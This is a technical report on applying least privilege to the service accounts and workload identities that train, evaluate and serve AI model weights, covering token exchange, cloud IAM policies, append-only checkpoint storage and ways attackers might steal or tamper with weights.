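# Least privilege for service accounts, training jobs and inference workloads

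## Machine identities that touch model weights

Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access its work requires. At a company that trains large AI models, the files that most need this protection hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model can do. People rarely open these files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. Software does most of the reading and writing, and each program authenticates and holds access rights under a machine identity. Anyone who takes over that identity gains those rights.

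A single set of weights passes through several machine identities on its way from training to users. First, a CI/CD system, which automatically builds, tests and releases software, uses a CI builder identity to package the training program into an image that a cluster of machines can run. The cluster then starts the image as a training job on thousands of processors. The job reads its data and adjusts the weights for weeks, periodically sending its current state to a checkpoint writer. This program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, usually with the training state, from which the run can resume after a crash. An evaluation reader loads some of the checkpoints to test them. Once the developer picks one for release, every machine in the serving fleet, the group that answers requests, loads it into memory. People write the code and approve the release, but nobody needs to open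 the weights file along the way.

The US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts on how to prevent the theft of model weights. Its report (RAND, 2024) lists five environments where a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, a public interface for customers, and on-premises installations. Only on-premises installations, where another organization runs the model on its own machines, fall outside the path described above.

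### The vocabulary of access control

Authentication verifies who is making a request. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as verifying the identity of a person, adding "or other agent external to the protection system" in brackets. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, now lists processes and devices alongside users.

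Authorization is the separate decision about what the authenticated party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder call that party a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability, so when something goes wrong, the record identifies a principal, which may not be a human being.

A service account is a principal that programs use, with a named account in a cloud or cluster. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a cluster, and its *Service Accounts* documentation says that programs inside or outside the cluster can use an account's credentials to identify themselves as that account. Google Cloud gives a typical use, an application on a virtual machine that needs to read the storage bucket holding its data. Its guide to securing service accounts explains that a service account is also a resource that other principals can be given access to. A principal with the right permission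 can impersonate the account, which means obtaining credentials for it.

A role is a set of permissions that an identity can hold or take on. Google Cloud's "basic" roles contain thousands of permissions across all its services, while a custom role can contain just one. A policy is a rule that specifies which principal holds which permissions on which resource. For example, a policy on a checkpoint bucket could allow the checkpoint writer only to create new files there.

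After a program authenticates, it usually receives a token, a piece of data that it attaches to each later request. Many tokens, including Google Cloud's access tokens, are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Anyone who finds a bearer token leaked from a training job can therefore use it just as the job would. An API key serves a similar purpose but lasts longer. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines it as a static credential that authenticates software to an external service.

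An audit log records which principal did what, to which resource, and when. Google Cloud's logs show the service account behind a request but not the application that used the account. If two applications share an account, an investigator may be unable to tell which one made a request.

The industry does not use these terms consistently, as Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation. Microsoft uses "workload identity" for any identity that an administrator assigns to software. From here on, the term means only a machine identity that a workload (a running program or group of programs) receives by proving where and what it is, without a stored secret.

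### The principle of least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege as one of eight design principles for protection systems. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job, so the principle covered software from the start. Their main reason was that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

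The principle is easy to write down in terms of sets. Let *G* be the permissions that an identity holds and *N* the permissions that its work needs. Least privilege asks for *G* = *N*. The two ways of missing that target have very different symptoms. If something is in *N* but not in *G*, the program fails with an error and an engineer hears about it, perhaps at night. If something is in *G* but not in *N*, nothing happens at all, until somebody else finds a use for it. (This is a large part of why machine identities tend to gain rights and seldom lose them.)

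*N* also changes over time. Google Cloud's guide gives the example of an application that needs configuration data only while it starts up. If one account holds every right the application ever needs, it has too many rights almost all the time. A training job is an extreme case, because it may read an earlier checkpoint in its first minutes and then run for weeks without needing to read one again, unless it crashes.

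Default permissions are often far from *G* = *N*. Some Google Cloud services create a default service account and, depending on the organization's settings, give it a role that lets it read and modify every resource in the project. Google Cloud describes this grant as a convenience that the services do not need in order to work.

### What changes when the principal is software

Much of the protection around employees' accounts assumes that a person is logging in. Multifactor authentication, for example, requires the person to confirm a login with something besides a password, such as a prompt on a phone. Workload identities, the accounts that software uses, cannot do this, as Microsoft notes in its guidance on their risks, so software needs another way to prove its identity. Microsoft set October 1, 2025 as the start of mandatory multifactor authentication for people who create, change or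 delete Azure resources through command-line tools and programming interfaces. Some customers had been running scripts under ordinary user accounts, and Microsoft advised them to move those scripts to workload identities.

Software also runs unattended. A job that restarts overnight has to obtain its credential without human help, so the program needs access to the credential or a means of getting one. Anyone who can run code in the same place may have that access too. And a service account has no owner who would see an alert about an unfamiliar login and realize that they hadn't made it.

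Machine identities outnumber human ones many times over in the available counts, and many programs may share a single identity. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a single configuration of an AI agent may run as thousands of workload instances at once. The same is true of a serving fleet. Infrastructure can give each instance its own credential, but if all the instances still act as one service account, an impostor's request is hard to pick out from thousands of others made under the same name.

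The last difference is administrative. A company creates an employee's account on hiring, adjusts it on a transfer and closes it on departure, and in many companies a manager periodically certifies that each person still needs their access. Service accounts belong to no employee, so these procedures don't cover them. They are also easier to create. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* contrasts user accounts, whose creation may depend on special privileges and complex business processes, with service accounts, which cluster users can create on demand for a specific task. This supports least privilege by making it easier to give each task its own account, but it also means that accounts can accumulate with nobody responsible for closing them.

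*Google Cloud Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* (2022) gives two good reasons to use service accounts: a pipeline keeps working after the person who wrote its code has left, and fewer people need direct access to the systems that the pipeline manages. The second reason fits one of RAND's priorities, reducing the number of people with authorized access to weights. But the service account now holds the rights that those people had. If it replaces ten engineers who could each replace the production weights, anyone who can change the code that runs under it can still replace them indirectly.

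### One developer, five identities

From here on, this report uses an invented AI developer as its example. The developer keeps its checkpoints in one storage system, with a separate folder for each training run and one folder for released models. It has one machine identity for each step of the path described at the start.

| Identity | Must read | Must write | Has no need to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
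| CI builder | Source code and approved outside packages | Program images for training and serving | Touch any checkpoint |
| Training job | Training data, its program image, the checkpoint it resumes from | Progress metrics | Read other runs or released models |
| Checkpoint writer | The state that the training job hands over | New checkpoints in its own run's folder | Read, overwrite or delete stored checkpoints |
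| Evaluation reader | The checkpoint under test and the test questions | Scores | Change any checkpoint |
| Serving fleet | Released weights and the serving program | Request logs and metrics | Read unreleased models or change any weights |

An attacker who takes over one of these identities can steal the weights, tamper with them, or use it to reach other systems.

Theft is the best-studied danger. RAND concentrates on weights because they condense everything expensive about a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from before mid-2024. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. In the example, theft is the main danger from the serving fleet, which reads finished models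 and takes requests from the internet, and from the evaluation reader, which reads models that the developer has not released. Both fall under Google Cloud's rule of thumb that a service account with full access to a sensitive bucket is effectively as valuable as the bucket.

The evaluation reader may not need access to the weights at all. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and it recommends interfaces that make copying hard. A test that sends questions and scores the answers could use such an interface. Research that fine-tunes the model or inspects its internal activity is harder to do through one. The example developer does both kinds of work, so its evaluation reader keeps read access, but splitting it into two identities, one for each kind of work, would be an obvious improvement.

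The checkpoint writer poses a particular risk of tampering. (RAND's report excludes model integrity from its scope, so this argument is based on how the systems work.) An attacker who can overwrite a stored checkpoint can substitute altered weights, which the evaluation reader and perhaps the serving fleet will later load. Deleting checkpoints is cruder but could still destroy weeks of computation. The create-only permission in the table blocks both attacks on checkpoints already in storage. It does not stop an attacker inside the checkpoint writer from corrupting the next checkpoint or sending a copy elsewhere, because the weights pass through the program's memory. The training job has the same weakness. Storage permissions can't stop either program from sending out weights it already holds, so the developer also has to limit where both programs can send data.

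The CI builder may be the most dangerous of the five identities in the table, even though it has no right to touch a checkpoint. The training job and the serving fleet run the images it builds, so anything an attacker inserts into an image will run with the permissions of that job or fleet. Google Cloud warns more generally that a user who can modify a build pipeline or a virtual machine may be able to use the permissions of the service account attached to it, even without permission to impersonate that account. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker could reach after taking over one identity, including through other identities. The CI builder's blast radius includes released weights, checkpoints and training data.

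### Why this is an insider problem

In security, an insider is someone who misuses access that the organization meant them to have, and a compromised machine identity closely fits that description. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND notes that measures against them also help against outsiders who masquerade as insiders. Some of the usual measures, such as training staff, have no equivalent for a service account, so permissions and monitoring matter more. Monitoring has one advantage here because software behaves repetitively. Microsoft sells a detection service that learns how a workload identity normally signs in, over 2 to 60 days, and flags a new network address, target or type of credential. That should catch many thieves who carry a stolen token to their own machine. The service has much less to detect if the attacker stays inside the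 evaluation job, on the usual machine, and reads the usual bucket. RAND expects the size of frontier weights to make theft easier to notice, but these identities routinely make large transfers. An evaluation reader fetching a 2-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit link needs about 27 minutes, and the storage log will look much the same whatever the purpose. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content," meaning that it can prove a trusted process is making the request, but not what the process will do next.

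### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how far least privilege reduces these dangers in practice comes in several kinds, of uneven quality. Analysis of a permission system can determine what a policy allows, such as whether a create-only checkpoint writer could overwrite an old file, but not how many developers have written such a policy. When security researchers demonstrate an attack, they prove that a route from one identity to another exists in the configuration they tested. This is a good reason to close the route but weak evidence of how common it is. Incident reports are better evidence of what attackers actually do, but the victim often writes them and decides what to leave out.

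Estimating frequencies requires measurements across many organizations, and a good share of these come from companies that sell identity products, often using their own customers' accounts. Audit logs are the closest thing to a direct record of which rights an identity used, provided that the necessary logging was on and the identity was not shared. Expert judgment, such as RAND's interviews, helps most where attacks stay secret, though RAND calls its feasibility scores rough averages of differing opinions. Statements by AI developers and standards bodies, including RAND's proposed security levels, are good evidence of what an organization has promised or recommended, but much weaker evidence of what the policy on its checkpoint bucket currently allows.

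## How a workload proves who it is and receives a short-lived credential

A program can authenticate to a cloud with a stored key or with proof of where it runs and what it is. Stored keys are simpler. An engineer creates one, saves it where the program can read it, and forgets about it. The key works from anywhere until somebody deletes it.

Kubernetes used to create a token of this kind for every service account. *KEP-1205* (2019), the design proposal for replacing these tokens, lists their flaws. The old tokens never expired, so a stolen one worked for as long as the account existed. They named no intended recipient, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. The cluster stored them in objects called Secrets, so any component that could read an account's Secrets had at least the account's permissions. According to Google Cloud, organizations tend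 not to restrict access to these objects very strictly.

Long-lived keys are still in use. In a July 2026 post, Tailscale, which sells networking and access software, attributes this partly to effort and describes two alternatives. The first is a vault that holds the long-lived key, never gives it back, and issues short-lived credentials in its place, but Tailscale says people don't do this because it takes too much work to set up and maintain. The second is a proxy, which Tailscale also sells, that adds the key to each outgoing request so the program never holds it. Both are useful where a service accepts only a fixed key.

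Workload identity needs no such key, because the infrastructure that starts a program already has a record of the machine and account it uses, and can issue a signed statement identifying both. The program exchanges this statement for temporary credentials.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the example developer's evaluation reader runs in a Kubernetes cluster and needs a checkpoint from a bucket in a commercial cloud. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each a group of one or more containers on a single machine, or node. An agent called the kubelet starts the pods on each node, and the API server handles requests to the cluster. Before the first run, the developer registers the cluster with the cloud as an outside issuer of identities and writes a rule specifying which service account may take on the checkpoint-reading role. Engineers call this arrangement federation, and CI systems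 outside the cluster can use it too. Each run then goes as follows:

1. The kubelet starts the evaluation pod under the service account `evaluation-reader`. It requests a token for that account from the API server, through an interface called TokenRequest, and gives the cloud's token service as the intended recipient.
2. The API server writes a JSON Web Token, a short text with a list of claims about the account, and signs it with the cluster's private key. Anyone can read the claims, but changing one invalidates the signature. The kubelet saves the token as a file in the pod.
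3. The program, usually through a library from the cloud provider, sends the token to the cloud's token service and requests credentials for the role.
4. The token service obtains the cluster's public key, verifies the signature, and compares the claims with the developer's rule.
5. If everything matches, the token service returns temporary credentials, which the program uses in its requests for the checkpoint. The storage service still decides whether the role permits each request.

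Four claims matter most in step 4.

| Claim | Value for the evaluation reader | What could happen without the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer (`iss`) | The developer's cluster | A token from somebody else's cluster, with an account of the same name, would work |
| Subject (`sub`) | `system:serviceaccount:evals:evaluation-reader` | Any service account in the cluster could take on the role |
| Audience (`aud`) | The cloud's token service | Another service that received the token could forward it to the cloud |
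| Expiry (`exp`) | One hour after issue | A copy from today would still work next year |

The subject consists of the account's name and its namespace, a subdivision of the cluster (here `evals`). It includes nothing about the program's code. Every pod that runs under `evaluation-reader` gets the same subject, so anyone who can create pods under that account can obtain the role.

The audience check protects against a recipient reusing a token at another service. If the evaluation reader also authenticates to an internal dashboard to report its scores, an attacker who breaks into the dashboard can collect the reader's tokens, but the cloud will reject them if they were issued only for the dashboard. This protection depends on the service receiving the token, because KEP-1205 makes each service responsible for checking that it is in the audience list and rejecting the token if it isn't. A token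 can also list several audiences, and any of them could present it to the others, so KEP-1205 warns that such a list implies a high degree of trust between them.

Kubernetes also writes the pod's name and unique ID into the token, and the API server uses them to reject the token once the pod is gone. A cloud's token service normally relies on the signature and claims without contacting the API server. The Kubernetes project warns that such a verifier will accept a deleted pod's token until it expires. An administrator can't revoke a single token, because Kubernetes keeps no central record of the tokens it has issued. Deleting and re-creating the service account invalidates all its tokens at the API server, but a verifier that never contacts the API server will still accept them until they expire.

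By default, Kubernetes also puts a token for its own API server into every pod. The evaluation reader does not need it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a design for running AI agents on Kubernetes, recommends turning off this default for any pod that does not call the Kubernetes API.

### How AWS, Google Cloud and Azure differ

All three clouds map a Kubernetes service account to short-lived cloud credentials. Podala Narasimha lists the products: EKS Pod Identity and IAM Roles for Service Accounts on AWS, Workload Identity Federation for GKE on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Entra Workload ID on Azure. The differences that matter for least privilege are where the developer writes the matching rule and how loose that rule can be.

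With IAM Roles for Service Accounts on AWS, a trust policy attached to the role determines which service accounts can assume it. The policy lists the issuer and can set conditions on the subject and audience, including with wildcards. If the subject condition is missing, every service account in the cluster can assume the role. EKS Pod Identity instead stores the pairing of service account and role in EKS, and an agent on each node fetches the credentials.

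On Google Cloud, the developer can grant permissions to the Kubernetes account directly or let that account impersonate a Google Cloud service account, which adds another policy to configure correctly. Clusters in the same project share a pool of identities. If a test cluster and a production cluster in one project both have an `evaluation-reader` account in a namespace called `evals`, Google Cloud treats the two accounts as one identity, and whoever administers the test cluster can read production checkpoints. The developer should put the clusters in separate projects.

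On Azure, the administrator records the issuer, subject and audience on the application or managed identity that the workload will act as. Azure normally requires the values in the workload's token to match these exactly, which rules out loose wildcards but means each account needs a separate entry.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity across clusters, clouds and machines that may not run Kubernetes at all. SPIRE is the software that implements it. The steps are much the same, but SPIRE separates the proof about the machine from the proof about the program:

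1. Attestation of the node. A SPIRE agent on each machine sends a central server evidence of which machine it is on, such as an identity document that the cloud provider has signed for that virtual machine. The server verifies the evidence and gives the agent its own certificate.
2. Attestation of the workload. The program connects to the agent through a local socket, without any credential. The agent finds out from the operating system which process is at the other end, and from the kubelet which pod it belongs to. It then compares properties such as the namespace, the service account and the container image with entries that an administrator has registered.
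3. Issue. If an entry matches, the agent generates a key pair and the server signs a short-lived certificate containing the workload's name. The agent passes the key and the certificate to the program and renews them before they expire, by default after an hour.

An entry can require a particular container image, so the developer could refuse an identity to an evaluation pod that runs an unapproved image. However, an image that an attacker altered through the CI builder may well be approved. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with related work on workload identity, as the most mature option for authentication among the standards they compared. They also class SPIFFE as an identity layer with no authorization, so the developer still has to write the policy on the checkpoint bucket.

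A service that receives a certificate cannot reuse it elsewhere, as it could a bearer token, because the program proves that it holds the private key without sending it. An attacker inside the program can still copy the key. Kubernetes made pod certificates stable in version 1.37, according to *Kubernetes Pod Certificates*, a post from the gateway vendor API7, though a cluster still needs a separate signer to issue them. Reading a checkpoint from a cloud bucket usually still requires an exchange, and the resulting credentials work for whoever holds them.

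### What expiry buys

The most data a thief can copy with a stolen credential is the transfer rate multiplied by the time left before it expires. A 10-gigabit link carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying a 1-terabyte checkpoint takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A one-hour credential allows about 4.5 terabytes, enough for four copies of the checkpoint.

Shortening the credential's lifetime to ten minutes, the minimum KEP-1205 sets for a pod's token, still gives a thief time to copy 750 gigabytes. To limit the thief to one percent of the checkpoint, the credential would have to expire after 8 seconds. The thief is also unlikely to find a token that is about to expire, because the kubelet starts replacing each one at 80 percent of its lifetime. For a one-hour token, replacement starts after 48 minutes, so the token in the pod's file has at least 12 minutes left, enough to copy 900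 gigabytes.

Exchanging a cluster token for cloud credentials can also extend a thief's access. A thief who presents the token just before it expires receives credentials with their own lifetime, unless the cloud ties their expiry to the token's. If each lasts an hour, one stolen token gives nearly two hours of access, enough time to copy about 9 terabytes. An attacker who stays inside the pod has no deadline, because the kubelet keeps delivering fresh tokens.

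Expiry prevents later reuse of a stolen token, but does little to stop a thief who uses it while it is valid. Tokens end up in logs, crash reports, backups and old disk images, and one found there a week later will no longer work. Expiry also makes it easier to clean up after an intrusion. Once the developer has shut the attacker out of the pod, copied credentials stop working within an hour or two, even if nobody finds all the copies.

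To limit how much data leaves in the first hour, the developer has to reduce the transfer rate. At 10 megabits a second, only 4.5 gigabytes can leave in an hour, and the full checkpoint takes more than nine days. A serving fleet that sends out text could operate with a limit like this on outside connections. But the limit has to apply to the fleet as a whole, because a thousand machines sending 10 megabits a second each would together send 10 gigabits a second.

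Short token lifetimes also reduce reliability. If the API server can't issue tokens, pods whose one-hour tokens were due for replacement lose access after 12 minutes. An engineer responsible for a training run on thousands of processors has an understandable reason to ask for a longer lifetime.

### Replay, and tokens for other accounts

Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* adds the node's identity to bearer tokens to make a stolen token harder to use from another machine. An outside service can compare that identity with the machine making the call, but it must do this itself and needs separate proof of the caller's node. Kubernetes' own API server does not verify the node information when a program uses the token.

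Other programs on the node may legitimately hold the token. Kubernetes' *KEP-1855* explains that some storage drivers need the tokens of the pods they serve, citing an Amazon driver that exchanges these tokens for AWS credentials. An attacker who takes over such a driver could therefore gain the cloud permissions of the pods that use it.

An attacker may not need to steal a token, because TokenRequest issues one for any service account to any caller with permission to request it. A deployment tool with this permission across the whole cluster could request a token for `evaluation-reader`, addressed to the cloud's token service, and use it to read checkpoints. Audience binding doesn't prevent this, because the caller chooses the audience. Podala Narasimha excludes this permission from the roles of AI agents because it is a direct path to privilege escalation.

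Every kubelet needs a version of this permission, but Kubernetes lets a kubelet request tokens only for pods on its own node and requires it to bind each token to a pod. An attacker who controls a node can still obtain tokens for every account used by a pod on that node, so the developer should keep evaluation and serving pods on separate nodes.

Kubernetes 1.33 moved a further restriction into beta. According to Kubernetes' documentation on admission control, a kubelet may now request tokens only for audiences that pods on its node already use or that an administrator has explicitly allowed. An administrator might allow an audience when, for example, the kubelet needs an image registry token to download container images. Kubernetes (2025) gives a sample rule that allows a single registry audience, optionally for a single service account. In the example, a node whose pods use only the API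 server's audience can no longer obtain a token for the cloud.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which analyzes a 2026 intrusion, points out that this restriction is narrow. It limits the audience but not the choice of service account, and almost every pod uses the API server's audience, so that audience remains available nearly everywhere. The restriction also applies only to kubelets, so it wouldn't affect the deployment tool. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* explains that the component that enforces these limits ignores kubelets whose credentials do not identify their node in the standard format, so the restriction doesn't apply to those kubelets either.

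### Old keys that survive a ban

Kubernetes stopped automatically creating non-expiring tokens in version 1.24, but existing ones remained. To remove them, Kubernetes' *KEP-2799* introduced a cleanup that marks an old token invalid after a year without use and eventually deletes it.

The cleanup skips tokens that a pod still mounts and tokens that someone created by hand, which is still possible. For other tokens, it counts a year from the last use, no matter who used the token, so a thief who uses a stolen token every eleven months will keep it valid indefinitely.

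Bans on new cloud keys usually have the same gap, because they don't affect existing keys. If an engineer at the example developer made a permanent key for the evaluation reader years ago to debug something, that key still grants access to the bucket after the whole team has moved to workload identity, so the developer has to find and delete it.

### Theft of the issuer's signing key

Every check on a token depends on the cluster's private signing key staying secret. By default, the API server loads this key from a file on disk, and Kubernetes' *KEP-740* (2019) notes that anyone with privileged access to the server's files could copy it.

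A thief with the signing key can forge a token with any subject, audience and expiry date, and its signature will be valid. None of the four checks in the table stops this, because the thief fills in the expected values. The issuer has no issuance to log because the thief forges the token on their own machine. Only the permissions of the accounts the thief can impersonate and any separate authorization checks limit the thief's access. An attacker stole and used a signing key in this way at Hugging Face in July 2026.

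Forged tokens can keep working after the issuer replaces its signing key. Services that verify tokens keep copies of the issuer's public keys, and according to trackr.live, each service will accept forged tokens until it drops the old key, which takes hours for some software. An attacker copying data at 10 gigabits a second could take another 4.5 terabytes in each of those hours.

The usual advice is to keep the private key in a hardware security module or a cloud key service, which signs data on request and never releases the key. Kubernetes made support for such external signers stable in version 1.36. This stops anyone from copying the key, but the API server must still be able to request signatures, so an attacker who takes over the server can request them too. The attacker submits a token for `evaluation-reader`, the signer signs it, and the cloud accepts it. KEP-740 acknowledges that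 a malicious client could generate tokens this way. It proposes restricting which programs on the machine can connect to the signer, but that doesn't help if the attacker controls a program that is allowed to connect.

trackr.live recommends putting a constrained signer in front of the key. This is a small separate service that checks the issuer, subject, audience and lifetime of each token before passing it to the hardware, limits the rate of requests, and keeps its own log. The example developer's signer could refuse to sign any `evaluation-reader` token that lasts more than an hour or has an audience other than the cloud's token service. The Kubernetes design leaves room for this, because the external signer receives the full list of claims.

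Such a signer would still sign a forged request that looks normal. The claims alone don't show whether a real evaluation pod is waiting for the token, so the signer would need to check an independent record of running pods. But the attacker is still much worse off than with a copy of the key, because every forgery leaves a log entry and forging stops when the developer cuts off access to the signer. However, the developer can't issue new tokens while the signer is down.

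### What the specifications leave to configuration

Token lifetimes show how far a running cluster can be from what its documentation suggests.

Kubernetes documents a default token lifetime of one hour, and a typical pod's configuration requests 3,607 seconds for its API server token. But when Kubernetes introduced expiring tokens, many programs still read their token only at startup and would have failed when it expired. KEP-1205 therefore had the API server extend these tokens to one year, more than 8,000 times the lifetime in the pod's configuration, while reporting the shorter lifetime to the program. Tenable's *1.2.30 Ensure that the --service-account-extend-token-expiration parameter is set to false* lists the extension as still on by default and recommends turning it off. The extension applies to requests for exactly 3,607 seconds, so a cloud token requested for exactly an hour should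 last an hour.

Somebody has to inspect the running system to find out whether an AWS trust policy is missing its subject condition, whether the internal dashboard checks token audiences, and which tools may request tokens for other accounts, because no specification can show these things. Checking a token's lifetime takes about a minute and involves decoding a token from a running pod and subtracting its time of issue from its expiry.

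## Writing the smallest permission set for training, evaluation and serving

Once a program has a credential, the storage service checks each request the program makes against the developer's policies. The table below gives the example developer's policy for all five identities. This design analysis shows what a correct policy would permit, but not whether any real developer maintains one.

| Identity | Resources | Allowed actions | Conditions | Explicitly denied |
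| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CI builder | Source code, approved packages, image registry | Read code and packages, add new images | Build network; only while a build runs | All access to weights; replacing an existing image |
| Training job | Training data, its image, the checkpoint it resumes from | Read; write metrics | Training network; label matches the run; checkpoint readable for 15 minutes after each start | Other runs, released models, all writes to stored weights |
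| Checkpoint writer | Its own run's folder | Create new files | Training network; label matches the run; until the run ends | Reading, overwriting, deleting |
| Evaluation reader | One checkpoint, the test questions | Read; write scores | Evaluation network; label names the checkpoint; until the test ends | Other checkpoints, all writes to stored weights |
| Serving fleet | One released model, its image | Read; write logs and metrics | Serving network; label names the model; no time limit | Unreleased models, all writes to stored weights |

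Clouds already refuse any request that no policy allows, but the denials in the table's last column also guard against permissions added later. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, an explicit denial always takes precedence over a permission. The denials will therefore still hold if an engineer later gives the evaluation reader a broad role.

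The network condition stops a thief from using a stolen credential on their own machine, but not from inside the cluster. The label condition lets one policy cover many runs. EKS Pod Identity tags each pod's credentials with details including its namespace, service account and pod name, and AWS gives an example policy that allows a read only if a tag on the file matches a tag on the credentials. If each run has its own namespace, such a policy can restrict each run to its own files. Whoever starts a pod usually chooses its name, so the namespace is the safer tag to rely on, as long as the developer controls who can create pods in it.

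None of the five identities can put a model into the released folder. The developer needs a sixth identity for that, and it should exist only for the few minutes a release takes.

### A policy for the checkpoint writer

Google Cloud's ready-made Storage Object Creator role lets a workload create objects but not view, delete or overwrite them, according to *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*. On Amazon's storage service, S3, a single permission covers both creating and overwriting an object, so a create-only policy needs a condition. The policy below adapts examples from AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*.

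```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/writer-42"},
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/runs/42/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/runs/*",
      "Condition": {
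        "Null": {"s3:if-none-match": "true"},
        "Bool": {"s3:ObjectCreationOperation": "true"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

- `Version` is the edition of the policy language, not the date of the policy. `Statement` opens the list of rules.
- The first rule has the effect `Allow`, and its `Principal` is one role, the checkpoint writer for run 42.
- `s3:PutObject` is the permission to upload a file, whether or not the name is already in use.
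- `Resource` limits the rule to run 42's folder. The slash before the asterisk matters, because `runs/42*` would also match run 420.
- The second rule has the effect `Deny`, and the asterisk after `Principal` applies it to everyone, engineers included. It covers uploads to every run's folder.
- The `Null` line matches any request that lacks an `If-None-Match` header. A request with this header fails if a file of the same name already exists.
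- The `Bool` line exempts the pieces of a large upload, which can't carry the header. The final request, which assembles the pieces into a file, still needs it.

S3 refuses the upload only if both conditions match.

AWS added this kind of enforcement in November 2024 (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations*, 2024). Without enforcement, the header only prevents accidents, because an attacker can leave it out. CoreWeave (2026), an AI cloud company, documents the same header for its own storage, but a developer using that storage would need to check whether a policy can require it. Amazon's Mountpoint, a program that presents a bucket as a file system, has a similar weakness. AWS lists machine learning training among its uses and says it cannot modify existing files, but a thief with the job's credentials can use a different program.

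### Living with append-only storage

The policy doesn't let the writer delete files, but other identities with delete permission still can. When a file is deleted from a bucket with versioning, S3 keeps the old copies and makes a delete marker the current version. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains that a conditional write succeeds if the current version is a delete marker. An attacker who controls both the writer and an identity that can delete could therefore delete a checkpoint and save altered weights under its name. Adding a rule that denies deletion to everyone prevents this.

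Something still has to delete old checkpoints, because a run that saves 2 terabytes every hour for 60 days produces 2.9 petabytes. The usual solution is a lifecycle rule, under which the storage service deletes files after a set number of days. Any account that can edit this rule can use it to delete every checkpoint, so the developer should restrict edit permission as tightly as permission to delete checkpoints directly.

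Append-only storage also breaks training programs that keep the name of the latest checkpoint in a small file and overwrite it after every save. It complicates retries too. If an upload succeeds but the confirmation is lost, the second attempt fails because the file already exists, and the writer can't read the file to check that it is complete. Giving each attempt a unique name solves this but occasionally leaves a duplicate.

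The developer also wants to protect the released folder against overwriting, but a release normally copies an approved checkpoint there, and AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether those copies would work. According to its page on enforcement, copies into a protected folder fail, with or without the header, but its page on conditional writes lists copying as a supported operation. The developer will have to test whether a copy succeeds.

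### Measuring excess privilege

Using *G* for the permissions an identity holds and *N* for those it needs, as before, excess privilege is the set difference

*E* = *G* \ *N*,

meaning everything in *G* that is not in *N*. Google Cloud publishes the contents of its roles, so anyone can calculate *E* for a checkpoint writer there. Suppose the writer needs four permissions: one to create files and three to start, inspect and abort large uploads.

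| Role | Permissions held | Needed | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage Object Admin | 31 | 4 | 27 |
| Storage Object Creator | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Custom role | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The 27 excess permissions in the first row include reading and deleting checkpoints. The six in the second row let the writer view some project and policy settings, create folders and attach context data to files. Cutting the excess from 27 to six prevents the theft and destruction of stored checkpoints, but removing the last six is hardly worth an afternoon of an engineer's time. The size of *E* counts listing projects the same as deleting a model, so the developer has to look at which permissions *E* contains.

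It also matters where each permission applies. Suppose the bucket has 50 run folders and one released folder. Storage Object Admin has 14 permissions that act directly on files, so granting it across the bucket gives the writer 714 pairs of a permission and a folder. The writer needs only one of these pairs, the right to create files in its own folder, so 713 are excess. Switching to Storage Object Creator for the whole bucket leaves 101 excess pairs, keeping Storage Object Admin but restricting it to the writer's own folder leaves 13, and doing both leaves one.

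### Reads that the work requires

A training job needs to read checkpoints as well as write them so that it can resume after a crash. In many training programs the same process does both, so one identity must hold both rights. The create-only rule still protects the old files. Letting the job read its own run's checkpoints gives an attacker fairly little, because the job already holds the current weights in memory. Keeping it out of other runs' checkpoints matters far more, because those are different models. A job that starts from another run's checkpoint can receive a separate credential for that one file, with a minimum lifetime of 15 minutes on AWS.

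An evaluation job needs one version of one model. Creating a permanent role for each checkpoint would be tedious, so the developer can narrow a broader role for a single run. Google Cloud does this with a Credential Access Boundary, a list of up to ten rules that limit what a short-lived token can do. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a rule can restrict the token to files whose names start with specified text.

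According to the same document, a condition on file names lets the job read the checkpoint but not list its files, because a list request refers to the bucket and not to a file in it. To allow listing, the condition must also check the prefix in the list request. An engineer who doesn't know this will see the evaluation fail and may well fix it by granting access to the whole bucket.

The serving fleet is the hardest case. Every replica (a machine or group of machines that runs one copy of the model) must load the weights. A replica needs to read them only when it starts, but replicas start whenever traffic rises or a machine fails, so the fleet needs read access at all times. The developer can limit the fleet to one released model and one network, and reduce its excess privilege to zero, but an attacker who takes over a replica can still read the weights because the right to read them is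 in *N*.

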